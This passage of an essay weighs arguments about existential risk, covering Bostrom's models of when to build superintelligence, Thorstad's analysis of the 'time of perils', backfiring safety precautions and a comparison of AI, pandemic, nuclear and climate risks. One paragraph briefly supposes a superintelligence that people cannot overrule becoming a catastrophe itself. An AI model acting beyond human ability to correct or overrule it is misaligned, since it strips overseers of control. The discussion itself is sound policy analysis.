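This reply shows that a long future may be reasonably probable, but the mugging is about whether a particular action would change anything. A national programme with a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe isn't much like the stranger's offer, since people already act on small probabilities when they insure their homes against fire. But if $400 billion buys that chance, a $1,000 donation buys a chance of about one in 400 billion. A donor could reasonably answer that she is contributing to a joint effort, as a voter does, and should judge the effort as a whole, though she would then need some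 reason to believe it works.

### Guesswork in the probabilities

Bostrom admits that estimates of existential risk rely heavily on subjective judgement, but argues that people still have to decide what to do. For example, someone who can't tell whether a hungry lion lives in a cave has good reason to stay out.

He also warns against trusting calculations that give very low probabilities, because the calculations themselves may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and a one-in-100 chance of disaster in that case, the possible mistake adds a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate.

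The same doubt applies to very high estimates, since an argument that puts the chance of doom at 95% may also contain a mistake. Taken too far, this reasoning would also make every strange story seem probable enough to worry about, which is the problem in the example of the stranger and the wallet.

Shulman and Thornley reply more modestly that the probabilities often don't need to be accurate, as long as they are above some low value. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed about eightfold. That gap may not affect whether to fund a programme that is cheap and effective, or one that is expensive and useless. It matters most for programmes between these extremes.

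### What waiting costs

If advanced AI could cure diseases, delaying it could lead to more deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing.

In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it if all goes well. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so for any *x* below about 97%. This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the 97% limit would fall to 33%.

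The 97% also comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching at all, but most practical proposals would only delay a launch. About 170,000 people die each day, so about 62 million would die during a year's delay, or 0.8% of a population of eight billion. If superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, the delay would still be worthwhile for people now alive as long as it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If superintelligence would have prevented only half of them, a reduction of more than about 0.4 points would be enough.

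In Bostrom's more detailed models, launching quickly is best when the initial risk is low, but waiting a few years is often best when it is higher. The longest delays make sense when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If it progresses very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly progresses at all, waiting achieves little. Valuing future years of life less than present ones usually makes the best delay longer.

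In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. On the forum LessWrong, one critic predicted that people would quote the paper in support of acceleration even though it leaves out nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he does not think counting only existing people is the right view overall, though it may be part of a more plausible one. If future people count fully, the loss of 10¹⁶ possible lives easily outweighs 62 million deaths, and even very long delays can be justified.

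Delay could also slow economic growth. In earlier work, Jones found that people might reasonably accept a fairly large risk of extinction if AI both sped up growth and reduced mortality. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* allows for growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for taking a large risk.

### Precautions that backfire

Safety work can increase the danger it is meant to reduce. A system that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a book on existential risk, opposes developing such systems because their use by the military or for mining might be more dangerous than the asteroids.

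*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes a similar problem with AI. Suppose a company will launch a powerful system only if it thinks the chance of disaster is 10% or less. At first it estimates 20% and waits. Safety researchers then bring the risk down to 10%, and the company launches. Humanity now faces a 10% risk that it would otherwise have avoided, at least for now. If a less careful company had been about to launch the 20% version anyway, the same research would have halved the risk.

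Whether AI safety research helps therefore depends partly on how companies respond to it, which is a reason to combine research with rules on when companies may launch AI systems. This concern does not apply equally to all precautions, since better monitoring of wastewater for new viruses, for instance, is unlikely to encourage anyone to release one.

### Why a higher risk need not make prevention more valuable

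In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows that reducing existential risk does not always become more valuable as the risk rises.

Thorstad starts with a simple model, which he takes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity survives the present century, the expected value of that century and all later ones is

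*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*/*r*.

Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Multiplying that increase by what survival is worth gives

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

The risk cancels out. The table shows what happens when someone halves the risk, so that *f* is 0.5.

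| Risk per century | Increase in the chance of survival | Value of surviving this century | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 percentage points | 5*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 2% | 1 percentage point | 50*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 0.2% | 0.1 percentage points | 500*v* | 0.5*v* |

When the risk is high, cutting it by a fixed share raises the chance of surviving this century by more, but it protects less future because humanity will probably die out soon anyway. If the work instead cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is less valuable when the risk is higher. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%.

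On this model, even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one additional century of human life. That is still a great deal, but far less than Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. Thorstad notes that reducing the risk by a trillionth may do less good than lifting several people out of poverty. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad argues that correcting three common errors also lowers the leading estimates.

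Assuming that the future gets better raises the value of reducing risk much more for optimists, who think the risk is low, than for pessimists. If the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5*v* when the risk is 20% per century, but about 50,000*v* when it is 0.2%.

His result doesn't affect the cost-benefit argument, which counts only people alive now. The value of saving them doesn't depend on how long their descendants survive.

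### Will the danger pass?

Pessimists can restore the astronomical value of reducing existential risk by assuming that humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, after which the risk will become very low. On that assumption, humanity would have a good chance of a long and safe future if it survived this century.

Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's existential risk by a tenth, assuming the risk is 20% per century during a dangerous period. If the risk never falls, the reduction is worth 0.1*v*. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, the reduction is worth 160*v*. That value drops to 1.6*v* if the later risk is 1% per century, and to about 0.1*v* if the later risk is 0.01% but the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries.

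He compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, she should do a lot to survive it, because she may have a long life afterwards. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does this weekend, so she might do better to enjoy the time she has.

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting the danger to pass unconvincing:

- Humanity may become wiser. He accepts that institutions could become more patient and countries more united, but doubts that this would reduce the risk by anything like the amount required.
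- Richer societies may spend more on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model shows how this could eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology, and that governments may not spend the money wisely.
- People may settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids, but a superintelligence that could take over the Earth could probably reach Mars too.

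He sets aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, because it raises too many questions for his paper. This is probably the most important case for attitudes towards AI. If people manage to build a superintelligence that does what they want, it might help them control pathogens and prevent wars, and the danger of building the first one would have passed. But each new generation of AI systems might bring a similar danger, and a machine powerful enough to prevent every other catastrophe could become a catastrophe itself if people can't overrule it.

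Even a small chance that the danger will pass can greatly raise the value of reducing risk now. If someone gives a 5% chance to Thorstad's most favourable case and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 8*v*, 80 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain never to fall. Almost all of that value comes from the 5% possibility. The argument therefore relies on a small probability of a large gain, but 5% is far higher than the chance that the stranger has magic powers.

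*Extinction risk and longtermism* questions whether the risk is constant and suggests that, even if it is, it may be far below 0.1% a year. A risk that low would make the future longer and preventing extinction more valuable. But the paper defends the value of preventing extinction by giving up existential-risk pessimism, and Thorstad recommends something very close to that.

### AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

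The four dangers rank differently depending on the argument. Ord's estimates are a common starting point, though he published them in 2020, before the recent advances in AI.

| Danger | Ord's estimate of existential risk over about a century | Main cost of precaution |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | Delayed cures and growth |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | Public spending and limits on some research |
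| Nuclear war | 0.1% | Military and diplomatic concessions |
| Climate change | 0.1% | Replacing fossil fuels |

If people can remove the same share of each risk, the argument from the size of the future makes AI seem about 100 times as important as nuclear war. Cost-benefit analysis makes the two much closer in importance. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5% over the next century, and Shulman and Thornley think a war between the United States and Russia would probably kill billions of people, even if humanity eventually recovered.

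The case for spending on pandemic prevention doesn't depend on an estimate of extinction risk. Covid-19 may have cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have struck about once a century. Reducing the yearly chance of another one from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect the measures they propose to cost less than that and reduce the chance by more.

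For AI, whether a precaution passes a cost-benefit test depends on the precaution. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over ten years for AI safety and governance, about 3% of their itemised budget. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending would break even if it reduced the risk to Americans by 0.0003 percentage points, or one in 330,000. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore support safety research even for someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely, as long as the research has some effect. A pause of several years could sacrifice far more in lives and growth, so it would need to reduce the risk by far more.

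AI may also fit the time of perils better than the other dangers. Building the first superintelligence could be a one-off event, whereas nuclear weapons and the knowledge of how to engineer viruses could remain threats for as long as they exist. If so, the argument from the size of the future is stronger for AI than for nuclear war or pandemics, unless safe AI would also help control those risks.

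Extinction-based arguments are relatively weak for climate change, because even Ord thinks the most extreme warming might not destroy humanity's future. But floods, heat and failed harvests would justify a great deal of government spending to cut emissions even if the chance of extinction were zero. American agencies have put a price on the damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide, including damage to people in other countries.
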